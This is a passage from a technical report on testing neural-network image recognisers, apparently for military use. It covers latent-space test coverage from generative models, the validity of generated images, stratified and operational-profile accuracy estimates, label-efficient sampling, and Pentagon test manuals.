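The designs described so far need a list of factors. A simulator supplies one, because its programmers had to define variables such as wind speed and visibility, but a photograph consists only of pixels. Since about 2020, software testing researchers have tried to derive the factors from the images themselves. They train a generative model, a neural network that produces new images resembling its training data, and use the numbers from which it generates each image as the test factors.

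### From pixels to coordinates

A picture of 64 by 64 black or white pixels is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and nearly every point in that space looks like static. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) uses the example of dSprites, a public collection of pictures of white shapes on a black background. Five numbers are enough to draw any picture in it: the shape, its size, its rotation, and its horizontal and vertical position. Researchers expect real photographs to need more numbers, but still far fewer than they have pixels, an assumption called the manifold hypothesis.

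A variational autoencoder learns such numbers without anyone specifying what they represent. It consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, its latent coordinates, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. The training goals are that the decoded image should resemble the original and that the coordinates of the whole training set should look like draws from independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the second goal sets the distribution of the coordinates, a tester can draw a new list from those bell curves, decode it, and usually get a plausible image that was not in the training data.

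Two other kinds of generative model also start from latent coordinates. An adversarial network trains its generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears, often guided by a written description.

Each row of the test design is a list of coordinates. The decoder generates an image from them, and the system under test classifies it. The decoder replaces the physical process g that turns a scene into pixels, and the learned coordinates replace the planner's factors.

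### Counting combinations of handwritten digits

Byun and Rayadurgam made an early proposal of this kind in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), with funding from the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA. They trained an autoencoder with eight coordinates on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and divided each coordinate into three sections of equal probability. For a standard bell curve, the cuts fall at about −0.43 and +0.43. The sections form 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and manifold combination coverage is the share of these that contain at least one test image.

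They compared it with two measures based on the classifier's neurons, the units that make up the network. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one image activates. Neuron boundary coverage counts neurons whose activation goes beyond the range seen in training. The test images came from EMNIST, a larger collection with 28,000 images of each digit. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Manifold combination coverage | Neuron coverage | Neuron boundary coverage |
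|---|---|---|---|
| Only the digit 1 | 14.1 | 73.3 | 0.5 |
| Only the digit 4 | 29.9 | 73.4 | 4.5 |
| All ten digits | 83.6 | 73.5 | 14.6 |
| MNIST training images | 88.8 | 73.5 | 0.0 |

Manifold combination coverage would reveal that a test set containing only ones is missing nine digits, but neuron coverage would not, because that set activates almost as many neurons as a set with all ten digits.

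The figure of 83.6 per cent is harder to interpret, because a tester cannot tell from it alone whether the empty combinations are gaps in the test. If handwritten digits filled the latent space as evenly as the method assumes, 280,000 images would almost certainly reach all 6,561 combinations, but about a sixth stayed empty. Perhaps nobody writes digits that fall in those combinations, or the autoencoder spread the digits less evenly than intended.

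Coverage is also useful only if it leads to failures that testers would otherwise miss. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl tested this in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* by picking images one at a time from a large pool and keeping only those that reached a new combination. On digits, about 7 per cent of the images they kept made the classifiers fail, compared with 11 per cent of randomly chosen ones. On road images for a network that steers a car, 40 to 65 per cent of the images selected with the finer of two grids caused failures, compared with 16 to 17 per cent of random ones. A simpler method, picking the images on which the network was least certain, did better on both, with 31 to 41 per cent of the selected images causing failures on digits and 56 to 78 per cent on roads.

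### Covering arrays over latent coordinates

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa found several faults in the 2020 proposal. Some of an autoencoder's coordinates carry no information about the image, and counting them distorts the coverage. The encoder also assigns coordinates to images unlike anything in its training data. The number of full combinations of coordinate values is impractically large, around 10⁸¹ for some of the datasets they used.

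Their own measure, input distribution coverage, drops the empty coordinates, filters out unfamiliar images, and counts combinations of a few coordinates at a time, usually three. It also leaves out combinations that are very unlikely under the latent distribution. With many coordinates, nearly all draws from the bell curves lie at a similar distance from the centre; with 30, the distance averages 5.4 with a standard deviation of 0.7. Testers can therefore define ordinary images as those in one shell around the centre and rare images as those in a shell further out.

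The factors behind each dSprites image are known, so the measure could be checked against them. In one comparison, a test set contained shapes of two sizes and covered 61 per cent of the three-way combinations. Adding some 12,000 images of a third size raised coverage to 71 per cent, while adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63 per cent. Images with new features increased coverage more than extra images with the same features in 585 of 750 such comparisons. Rotation was an exception, partly because a square turned by 90 degrees looks the same.

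They also report that coverage and the number of failures rose together, with rank correlations of 0.99 to 1. This is weak evidence. Each test set contained the previous one plus more images, so both numbers would have risen whatever the coordinates meant.

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) turned the measure into a way to generate tests. It builds a covering array over the latent coordinates and decodes each row into an image. For photographs of house numbers, the autoencoder has 30 useful coordinates, each cut into 20 sections. The sections form about 32 million three-way combinations, and 29,702 images cover all the feasible ones.

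They tried the method on five collections: digits, clothing, house numbers, simulated driving scenes, and runway images from which a network estimates an aircraft's heading. They had no correct answers for the generated images, so they ran two networks on each and counted a fault when the networks disagreed. For the runway and driving networks, disagreement meant outputs with opposite signs that differed by more than 5 per cent of the output range. In the table, ordinary images come from the shell that holds 99 per cent of the latent distribution, and rare ones from a shell that holds about 0.01 per cent. The last column is the sum of the two networks' error rates on real test images. Two classifiers can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so they cannot disagree on those images more often than that sum.

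| Collection | Disagreement on ordinary generated images | Disagreement on rare generated images | Most possible on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5.2% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
| Clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% | 8.3% |
| Runways | 12.9% | 17.0% | – |
| Driving | 6.0% | 6.0% | – |

Rare images made the networks disagree more often than ordinary ones did in four of the five collections, and nearly four times as often for digits. For digits, the covering array covered every feasible combination in the outer shell with 16,100 images in 74 seconds. Random sampling drew 1.5 billion latent points in an hour, but only 158,000 lay in the shell, and they covered 88 per cent of the combinations. The array found at least 50 times as many faults among rare images as SINVAD, an earlier program that searches the latent space for failures. Among ordinary digits,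 SINVAD found more faults, 842 to the array's 671, until Dola and colleagues generated a second set of tests from the same array.

*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN targets rare inputs instead of a model's weaknesses, which rare inputs may not expose. The driving results support this objection, but the digit results do not.

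The last column shows that even on ordinary generated images, the classifiers disagreed about twice as often as they possibly could on real ones. This could be because the covering array gives unusual combinations more weight than they have in the real collection, or because some generated images have no clear right answer. Counting disagreements cannot separate these explanations, and it also misses every image on which both networks make the same mistake.

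### Coordinates without names

A planner who lists light and range as factors knows what they mean, but a coordinate in an autoencoder's latent space may correspond to light, to a mixture of light, range and the angle of the vehicle, or to nothing recognisable. Developers call a latent space disentangled if each coordinate controls one separate feature.

Unlabelled images alone cannot ensure this. Suppose that two coordinates, z₁ and z₂, stand for darkness and distance, and that both follow standard bell curves. Now define

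a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The coordinates a and b are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A decoder that first converts them back into darkness and distance would draw the same images as the original decoder, just as often. Both versions therefore fit the training data equally well, but each coordinate in the second mixes darkness with distance. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved more generally that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions about the model and the data.

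If only darkness affects performance, with an effect of −0.5z₁, the effect in the mixed coordinates is −0.35a − 0.35b, so one active factor becomes two. With 32 coordinates, the effect could be spread over all of them, which would remove the sparsity that small designs rely on. An interaction of −0.5z₁z₂ becomes −0.25a² + 0.25b². A two-level design sets a and b to −1 or +1, so these terms always cancel, and testers could not detect the interaction however many runs they made.

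Even the number of coordinates depends on the autoencoder. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa trained four autoencoders on one collection of small colour photographs and found 11, 11, 25 and 63 coordinates that carried information. They write that no method yet exists for accurately counting the features in a latent space or identifying them.

Proponents argue that test coverage does not require the coordinates to have names, which is true if the aim is only to find failures. But a flight crew cannot carry out an instruction to fly with coordinate seven at −1.2, and a commander cannot use a report that the system performs poorly at that value.

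Testers can recover much of the coordinates' meaning with a modest number of labelled images. If they know the light level and range for a few hundred images, they can encode the images, use regression to find the direction in latent space along which each factor changes, and then vary the factors along those directions. This recovers only recorded factors, so a camouflage pattern that nobody noted would remain mixed in with everything else.

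### What the generator has not seen

A generator's coordinates describe variation in its own training data. An autoencoder trained only on MSTAR's grassland scenes, for example, would have learned nothing about forests. If the developers of a recognition model never photographed a certain camouflage pattern, and an autoencoder learns from the same photographs, testers have no reason to expect any of the autoencoder's coordinates to produce that pattern. A covering array built from those coordinates can reach 100 per cent coverage without including the pattern.

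Applying the encoder to real images does not solve the problem, because it still returns coordinates for a vehicle with the new pattern, possibly in a region that the test has already covered. Input distribution coverage avoids this mistake by filtering out unfamiliar images, but as *TEASMA* (2023) points out, it then measures coverage only for inputs that follow the training distribution. Images with new patterns would therefore not increase a test set's measured coverage, even though a tester concerned about performance in the field needs them most.

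The filters also give different results and are slow. Of the same 2,000 altered photographs, three filters accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845. The filter that Dola, Dwyer and Soffa chose took more than two hours to check 10,000 images and accounted for over 99 per cent of the computing time.

A generator may leave out much of even its training data. In the CIT4DNN experiments, Dola and colleagues measured the share of real test images that had at least one similar generated image, using a second network to measure similarity. With the autoencoders they chose, the share was 90 per cent for runways and 75 per cent for digits, but only 27 per cent for driving scenes. Tests could therefore cover the whole latent space and still miss most of the kinds of road image in the real test set.

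Testers can reduce the problem by training the generator on a wider collection than the system's developers used, including images from earlier operations. They can then reverse the filter to flag new images that the developers' data do not cover. Byun and Rayadurgam tried something similar with an autoencoder that monitored a prototype for steering aircraft on the ground. The autoencoder's familiarity score fell at the end and edge of the runway and on stretches with skid marks, roughly in line with how rare such images were in the training data.

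### Valid images and correct labels

Moving through a latent space may also change what the image shows. If the starting image is a truck and the decoded image looks like a tank, a system that answers "tank" is right, but the test will record an error. The decoded image may also show nothing recognisable. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) found that earlier test generators did not check whether their images resembled the training data. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, still lists validity as a common difficulty for methods that work in latent space.

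Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to label images that had made a classifier fail. The images came from five generators, and two people labelled each one. The developers of one generator, SINVAD, had reported in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* that its latent space matches what people consider realistic. This was largely true for house numbers, since 90 per cent of SINVAD's images looked like house numbers to the people labelling them. But only 9 per cent of those images still showed the intended digit. In most cases, SINVAD had turned a five into another digit, which the classifier may have read correctly.

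Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, repeated the exercise with 364 judges and added a text-guided diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each task and type of generator, they produced 100 starting images, kept those the classifier recognised, and changed their latent coordinates in small random steps until the classifier gave a different answer. They counted how many of these apparent failures the judges found both valid and correctly labelled. The table gives the results for the larger of two step sizes.

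| Task | Autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small colour photographs | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model was best for photographs and worst for digits, possibly because it was originally trained on colour pictures. Over all five tasks, 38 per cent of its apparent failures were genuine, compared with 30 per cent for each of the other two types. Newer image generators are much better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so these shares are probably too low for current models. But a search for wrong answers still also selects images that the generator got wrong.

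A design that fixes its latent points in advance avoids this selection, but false alarms can still outnumber genuine failures when the tested system is good. Byun and Rayadurgam drew digits at random from an autoencoder that takes the desired label as an additional input, a technique that *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) developed further. They needed 300,256 images to get 1,000 apparent failures, which took six minutes. A person then spent 28 minutes reviewing the 1,000 and judged 663 to be genuine. The other 337 were mislabelled or too confusing even for a person. With the same number of images, a better classifier that failed on only one valid image in 10,000 would produce about 30 genuine failures, but still more than 300 false ones if the generator made as many mistakes as before.

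Automatic filters can do some of the checking, typically by passing an image through an autoencoder and rejecting it if the copy differs too much from the original. In Riccio and Tonella's study, two such filters agreed with the human judges 78 per cent of the time, but they made systematic mistakes. They accepted all 20 of SINVAD's pizza pictures, although the judges reached agreement on only ten and rejected four of those. For digits with altered backgrounds, they rejected about two-thirds of one program's images, most of which people could read easily. These filters also do not check whether the label is still correct.

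People can judge images of pizzas and digits in a second or two. Judging infrared or radar images would require trained analysts, and even they might not be able to tell which vehicle a generated radar image is supposed to show. None of the experiments described here used infrared, radar or overhead images.

### Words as factors

Stable Diffusion has 16,384 latent coordinates in this setup, too many to use as test factors. Its written prompt is more promising. A tester could cross two terrains, two light levels and two camouflage patterns in eight prompts, such as "a truck under a desert-pattern net in a forest at night", and generate 30 images from each with different starting noise. The words would set the listed factors z, and the noise would supply the unlisted variation u. Analysts could fit an ordinary factorial model to the 240 results. Maryam and colleagues used prompts only to name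 the task and the class of object, so their results do not show how well this would work.

The approach has two weaknesses of its own. First, the generator may omit something the prompt specifies, such as the truck's net, so someone has to check that each image shows its condition. Second, the tester has to choose the guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely images follow the prompt. A high value makes the images more faithful but less varied, so the variation within each condition, and therefore the measured failure rate, depends partly on the tester's choice.

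### Comparing generated and real images

The failure rate on generated images can be higher or lower than the rate on real ones, so it can't replace a measurement on real images. Byun and Rayadurgam's classifier was wrong on 0.85 per cent of real digits but only 0.33 per cent of randomly generated ones, even before they removed the false alarms. The covering arrays in the CIT4DNN experiments produced more disagreement than real images could.

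Testers can measure how closely the two agree by taking real images with known labels, encoding and decoding each one, and running the system on both the original and the copy. Suppose that in 200 pairs the system fails on 20 originals and 30 copies, including both images in 15 of the pairs. The correlation between the two scores is then 0.56. If testers also run the system on enough additional generated images, drawn in the same way as the copies, the formula for combining live and simulated runs shows that the 200 real images would give an estimate about as precise as 290 would on their own.

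A high correlation in such pairs also makes it more likely that a failure found among generated images will occur in reality. But the pairs include only scenes someone has already photographed. To confirm a failure in a new combination, such as a particular net in a particular kind of forest, testers still have to hang the net over a truck and fly past it.

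## How can accuracy in the field be estimated from a test?

Once testers have real runs in each condition, they still have to estimate the success rate in the field from the results. A balanced design gives every condition the same number of runs, which makes the effects of the factors easy to compare. But forces don't use a system equally often in every condition, so a simple average over a balanced test gives the success rate for a mix of missions that differs from the mix in the field.

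### Weighting by expected use

Take a system that identifies vehicles, and divide its use into four strata, which are groups of inputs that testers sample and score separately. Suppose its true accuracy is 0.95 in the open by day, 0.90 in the open at night, 0.85 in woods by day and 0.60 in woods at night. A test with equal numbers of trials will show an average of about 0.825. If half of all missions take place in woods at night, a tenth in the open by day and a fifth in each of the other two strata, the accuracy in use is

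0.1 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.745.

The balanced average is eight percentage points too high, even though nothing is wrong with the measurements behind it.

The calculation above is the stratified estimator. If wₕ is the share of use that falls in stratum h, and p̂ₕ is the accuracy that testers measure there in nₕ trials, then

p̂ = Σ wₕp̂ₕ, Var(p̂) = Σ wₕ²pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ.

A pass/fail trial with success probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the average of n independent trials has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Weighting a stratum's average by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variance of the weighted accuracy is the sum of these weighted variances across independent strata. With 100 trials in each stratum, the standard error of the weighted accuracy is 0.026.

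Testers can reduce the error by dividing the same 400 trials differently. Neyman allocation makes nₕ proportional to wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), which is the stratum's share of use times the standard deviation of a single trial there.

| Stratum | Accuracy | Share of use | Equal trials | Trials in proportion to use | Neyman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, day | 0.95 | 0.1 | 100 | 40 | 22 |
| Open, night | 0.90 | 0.2 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
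| Woods, day | 0.85 | 0.2 | 100 | 80 | 72 |
| Woods, night | 0.60 | 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 246 |
| Standard error of weighted accuracy | | | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

Most of the improvement comes from allocating trials by shares of use alone. Neyman's rule adds little here, and it requires knowing the accuracies the test is supposed to measure, so testers have to guess them from earlier trials or a pilot.

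This gain comes with a loss of power to compare conditions. With 100 trials per stratum, the test has 67 per cent power at the 5 per cent level to detect a drop in daytime accuracy from 0.95 in the open to 0.85 in woods. Neyman's rule leaves only 22 trials in the open by day, which reduces the power to 36 per cent.

### Operational profiles

The shares of use form an operational profile, an idea from software engineering. In the 1980s, the Cleanroom development method certified a program's reliability with tests that imitated expected use. The engineer John Musa described operational profiles in a 1993 article and built them into a wider method for testing reliability. For a telephone exchange, a profile might list how often people place ordinary calls, forward calls or change their settings, and testers would draw test cases in those proportions. Software engineers call this operational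 testing, a narrower use of the term than the Pentagon's.

Using the operational profile is well established for conventional software. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues described the practice as still at an early stage for machine learning. They knew of only two earlier studies that took the profile into account.

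Some of the same researchers, including two from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, had applied Musa's idea to image classifiers. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into cells so small that each should have only one correct label. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell and how often the classifier errs on random points inside it, then multiply the two rates and add up the results across cells. This is the stratified estimator with a very large number of strata.

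Their running example has only two input numbers but already needs 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. Ten inputs divided equally finely would need about 10²⁴, and most of those cells would contain no labelled data. Zhao and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than chance everywhere, so they treat its most frequent answer in an empty cell as the correct one. An empty cell where the classifier is consistently wrong would therefore count as a success.

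Zhao and colleagues' formula for the variance is more widely useful because it includes uncertainty about the profile. Suppose planners estimated the four shares of use from the records of 50 past missions. Sampling error in those shares adds a standard error of 0.021, about as much as the error from all 400 trials under Neyman's rule, and the combined standard error is 0.029. Running 4,000 trials instead of 400 would reduce it only to 0.022. The formula treats the shares as independent, but they can't be, because they add up to one. With the failure rates in these four strata, that assumption overstates the standard error from the shares, giving 0.030 instead of 0.021.

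They also assume that the available data are a random sample of field use, but acknowledge that this may not hold because developers usually collect similar amounts of data for every category. The same problem affects any accuracy figure reported without a profile. In its manual on testing AI-enabled systems, DoD (2024) defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions over a specific dataset, so the figure depends on the mix of conditions in that dataset.

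### Choosing which images to label

A force may have many recordings from the field but few correct labels for them. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that can easily collect scans but may need a biopsy to learn whether a tumour is malignant. To identify a vehicle under trees, someone may have to go and look. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes the general problem, in which testers have a fixed model and a pool of unlabelled inputs, and want to estimate the model's average error by labelling as few inputs as possible.

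*Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) points out that a random sample wastes labels when the model is accurate, because most of the sampled answers are correct. Suppose a model reports low confidence on a tenth of the images in a pool, and is wrong on 30 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the rest. Its true error rate is 3.45 per cent. A random sample of 200 images will contain about seven errors, and the estimated error rate will have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

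If the testers instead spend half of the 200 labels on the low-confidence images, they will find about 30 errors. They then have to undo the imbalance by giving each image a weight equal to its share of the pool divided by its share of the sample. This is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for low-confidence images and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the others. On average the result is

(30 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.8)/200 = 3.45 per cent,

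with a standard error of 0.8 points. Statisticians call this importance weighting. Its weak point is the large weight on images that seemed safe. One error among them raises the estimate by 0.9 points, nine times as much as an error among the low-confidence images.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when a model's confidence is misleading. They sorted images of handwritten digits into the 80 per cent on which the network was most confident, the next 10 per cent and the last 10 per cent, and drew 20, 40 and 40 per cent of the labelled sample from these groups. For three well-trained networks, the variance of the accuracy estimate was 0.20 to 0.38 times that of random sampling. They then trained three networks on data in which they had swapped the labels of two digits, such as 8 and 0. These networks were confidently wrong, and the variance was 2.9 to 3.8 times that of random sampling.

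The size of the loss follows from the allocation. If confidence carries no information, all three strata have the same accuracy, and the variance relative to random sampling is

0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25.

The method does worst when the field differs from the training data in ways that the model's confidence values do not reflect, and such differences are the main reason for testing in the field. If the testers had divided the labels among the strata in proportion to their size, the estimate would have been no worse than one from random sampling, even with useless confidence values.

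Li and colleagues proposed a more robust alternative called cross-entropy sampling. It selects images so that the outputs of the network's last hidden layer have nearly the same distribution in the sample as in the whole pool. In their experiments it needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision, including with the mislabelled training data. But two later comparisons by a group in Naples found that on a collection of photographs with 100 classes, the method's estimates did not reliably improve as the number of labels grew from 200 to 800, which suggests a bias that more labels do not remove.

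*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021), from the Naples group, put more emphasis on finding errors while estimating accuracy. It introduced DeepEST, which usually picks the next image based on suspicious ones it has already picked, but sometimes picks at random. DeepEST then corrects its estimate for the images' unequal chances of selection. One digit classifier was wrong on 132 of 10,000 images. With 200 labels, random sampling found about three of these errors, while DeepEST found 65 when guided by the network's confidence. Across five combinations of network and data, DeepEST's accuracy estimates were about as precise as those of the older methods.

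*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on 11 networks in 33,000 runs. Stratified sampling with a version of Neyman's rule was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, and simple random sampling was in 12. Most of the differences in precision were not statistically significant, so a tester who only wants an accuracy figure for networks like these gains little from the more elaborate methods. The methods differed much more in how many errors they found. On digits with 200 labels, random sampling found 15 errors on average, stratified sampling by confidence 38, and DeepEST 81, although DeepEST's accuracy estimates were among the least precise.

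In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) use each new label to help choose which image to label next. Choosing images this way biases a simple average, so they derived weights that remove the bias and also reduce the variance. *Active Surrogate Estimators* notes that methods of this kind usually count only the cost of labels. That suits a team with a large archive of recordings but not one that has to fly a new mission for each image, because these methods can only select images that have already been recorded.

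### Correcting machine labels

Testers can also have a second program check the system's output on every image, and use a small number of human judgements to correct the program's results. The arithmetic is the same as for the 20 flights corrected by simulation. If the program marks the system right on 70 per cent of all images from woods at night, but its figure for a random 200 of them is 10 points higher than the human analysts' figure, the corrected accuracy for the stratum is 60 per cent.

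In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) make this correction separately in each stratum and combine the results by weight. This helps because the program's ratings may be too high in one stratum and too low in another. The method also estimates how far to rely on the program in each stratum, so the program has less influence where it performs poorly. On a collection of machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings combined with the program's gave about as narrow a confidence interval as 600 human ratings alone would have. The method also narrowed the intervals for the share of spiral galaxies in a set of telescope images. It assumes the weights of the strata are known, and its guarantees hold only for large samples.

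The saving may come mostly from the strata. Fisch and colleagues compared their method with human ratings from an unstratified sample. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (October 2026), Liu, Zou and colleagues separated the effect of the strata from that of the correction. They used human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and human judgements of whether cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. They sorted the answers into ten strata by automatic score, allocated labels in proportion to each stratum's size, and averaged only the human labels. For some of the question-answering systems, the mean squared error was nearly three times as large without strata. With strata, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1 to 5 per cent. According to Liu and colleagues, *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification,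 Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) had already found that a correction adds less when strata are used in computer vision.

Liu and colleagues also used the automatic scores to estimate where human judgements would vary most, and moved labels there, following the idea behind Neyman's rule. Across the 19 question-answering systems, the change in squared error ranged from a 50 per cent reduction to a 72 per cent increase. In one of the bad cases, the program gave every answer in the top stratum a probability close to one of having good evidence, so the rule cut the stratum's labels from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77 per cent of those answers. Making the program's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations.

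A pilot sample of human labels can replace these guesses, but when Liu and colleagues used pilot labels to set the allocation and then included them in the estimate, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 per cent of the time. As a starting point, they recommend forming strata from automatic scores, allocating labels in proportion to stratum size and taking a weighted average of the human labels. Together with Li and colleagues' mislabelled digits, these findings support using a model's confidence to form strata, but not to decide which strata need few labels.

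### What a thousand frames are worth

A camera that records ten frames a second produces 1,000 frames in under two minutes, and their scores are correlated like those of the decisions within one mission. If each flight supplies m frames, and any two of them have scores with a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent frames by a factor called the design effect:

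1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If a flight supplies 1,000 frames and the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.1, the design effect is 100.9, so the frames give about as much information as 9.9 independent ones. More frames from the same flight cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 10.

An allocation that treats frames from the same flight as independent trials can give a much less precise estimate than expected. Suppose the 246 trials in woods at night are frames from only five flights. They then provide about as much information as 42 independent trials, and the standard error of the weighted accuracy is 0.040 instead of 0.020, even if all the trials in the other strata are independent. An analyst can avoid the mistake by calculating one score per flight and estimating the standard error from the spread between flights. But five flights give a very rough estimate of that spread, so a 95 per cent interval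 for the stratum has to extend 2.8 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

Correlation also makes most labels unnecessary. At the same correlation, twenty widely spaced frames from a flight give about as much information as seven independent ones, so labelling 2 per cent of the 1,000 frames gives 70 per cent of the information that labelling all of them would. Testers can spend the money they save on another flight.

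The label-saving methods estimate the accuracy that people would find by labelling the whole pool, so they do not remove this limit. A team with 20,000 frames from 20 flights could label every frame and know the system's accuracy on those flights exactly, but it would still have only 20 flights from which to predict its accuracy on the next one. Zhao and colleagues' method also assumes that successive inputs are independent, so it would overstate the precision of results from video.

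Analysts must also decide whether to count frames or encounters. Suppose the system is right on 900 of 1,000 frames in a slow pass and 50 of 100 in a fast one. Its accuracy is 86 per cent per frame, but 70 per cent if both passes count equally. A profile based on recorded frames gives slow passes more weight, but a commander is more likely to care how many vehicles the system identifies.

### When the profile is wrong

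A change in the profile alters the weighted accuracy even if the system stays the same. If the other three strata keep their relative shares, their combined accuracy is 0.89, and the overall accuracy is

0.89 − 0.29w,

where w is the share of missions in woods at night. Every additional ten percentage points of such missions lower it by 2.9 points. If planners can say only that the share will be between 30 and 70 per cent, they can report a range from 0.80 to 0.69. With the results for each stratum, a unit can recalculate the figure for its own operations. It needs no new labels for this, because its mission logs show where and when it flew.

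An allocation of trials that suits one mission profile can also be inefficient for another. Suppose half of the missions turn out to take place in the open by day and only a tenth in woods at night. The true accuracy is then 0.885. The standard error of the estimate is 0.026 for the test that followed Neyman's rule for the original profile, and 0.015 for the balanced test. Equal numbers of trials are therefore a reasonable choice when nobody knows how forces will use the system.

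An enemy may decide the profile. One who learns that the system does badly in woods at night can move vehicles only in those conditions, which lowers accuracy to 0.60. This is the worst-case profile, because no mix of the four strata gives a lower figure. A test report that includes the worst stratum shows how far an enemy could lower accuracy by choosing the time and place. Accuracy could fall below 0.60 if the enemy also changed something inside the stratum, such as the camouflage pattern, and no weights can correct for that.

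Estimating accuracy in the worst stratum, woods at night, requires enough trials there. With 100 trials, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.70. Neyman's rule happens to give this stratum 246 trials because it is also the most common. If the shares of use were 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, with woods at night the rarest, the rule would give it only 35.

When a test has many strata with few trials in each, the lowest observed accuracy is also likely to be too low by chance. If a system's true accuracy is 0.80 in each of 20 strata, and testers run 20 trials in each, the lowest observed accuracy will average about 0.62. Testers should repeat the trials in the stratum with the lowest result before reporting a weakness.

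Drift over time raises a similar problem. Guerriero and colleagues warn that a sample representative of expected use can overestimate accuracy if actual use changes. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* describes re-estimating accuracy after release by sampling and labelling recordings. This works for a weapon only if someone can later find out what the target was.

### Is an overall average meaningful?

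In the June 2013 memorandum to the Navy's test agency, DOT&E called the average across all conditions "typically a meaningless analytical result". Gilmore gave the extreme example of a system that never works in one set of conditions and always works in another, so its average of 50 per cent describes neither. He also noted that the requirement testers compare with the average is often based on different conditions from those in the test. He made exceptions for body armour and for tests in which the factors cannot vary.

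These objections are strongest against an unweighted average, which depends on how many runs the planners put in each condition. But someone deciding whether to field a system needs an expected rate. Guerriero and colleagues likewise point out that, for software, an estimate of accuracy in use lets developers set a threshold for release.

Results by condition may not be enough to choose between two systems unless they are weighted by how often each condition is expected in the field. Suppose a competitor to the example system has accuracies of 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74 in the four strata. It is worse than the example system in three of them and has a lower plain average, at 0.77 against 0.825. But under the expected profile its accuracy is higher, at 0.758 against 0.745. The competitor is the better choice if more than about 45 per cent of missions take place in woods at night.

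Supply planning also depends on the weighted rate. If each correct identification leads to one hit and each error wastes a missile, 100 hits take about 134 missiles at an accuracy of 0.745. A planner who relied on the balanced average of 0.825 would order 121.

Gilmore's example also points to a limit of the weighted rate. A commander who knows that a system never works in one set of conditions will stop using it there, and its success rate in use will rise from 50 to 100 per cent. The profile therefore depends partly on what users learn from the test report. If units stop using the example system in woods at night, where half of their missions take place, its accuracy on the remaining missions will be 0.89, but they will need another way to identify vehicles in woods at night.

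## What do Pentagon rules now ask for, and can the test offices do it?

Two manuals govern operational tests of learned systems. Douglas Schmidt, then the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approved both on 9 December 2024. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) sets out what a programme's master test plan must contain, whether or not the system uses AI. DoD Manual 5000.101 adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Both were still in force in July 2026, when the official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications* from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), showed them with their original date and no amendments. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Department's acquisition university, shows no later change to their parent instruction, though the log is incomplete.

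The Department also publishes guidebooks for developmental testing. They are advisory, but they discuss the shortcomings of the older designs in more detail than the rules do.

### What a test plan must contain

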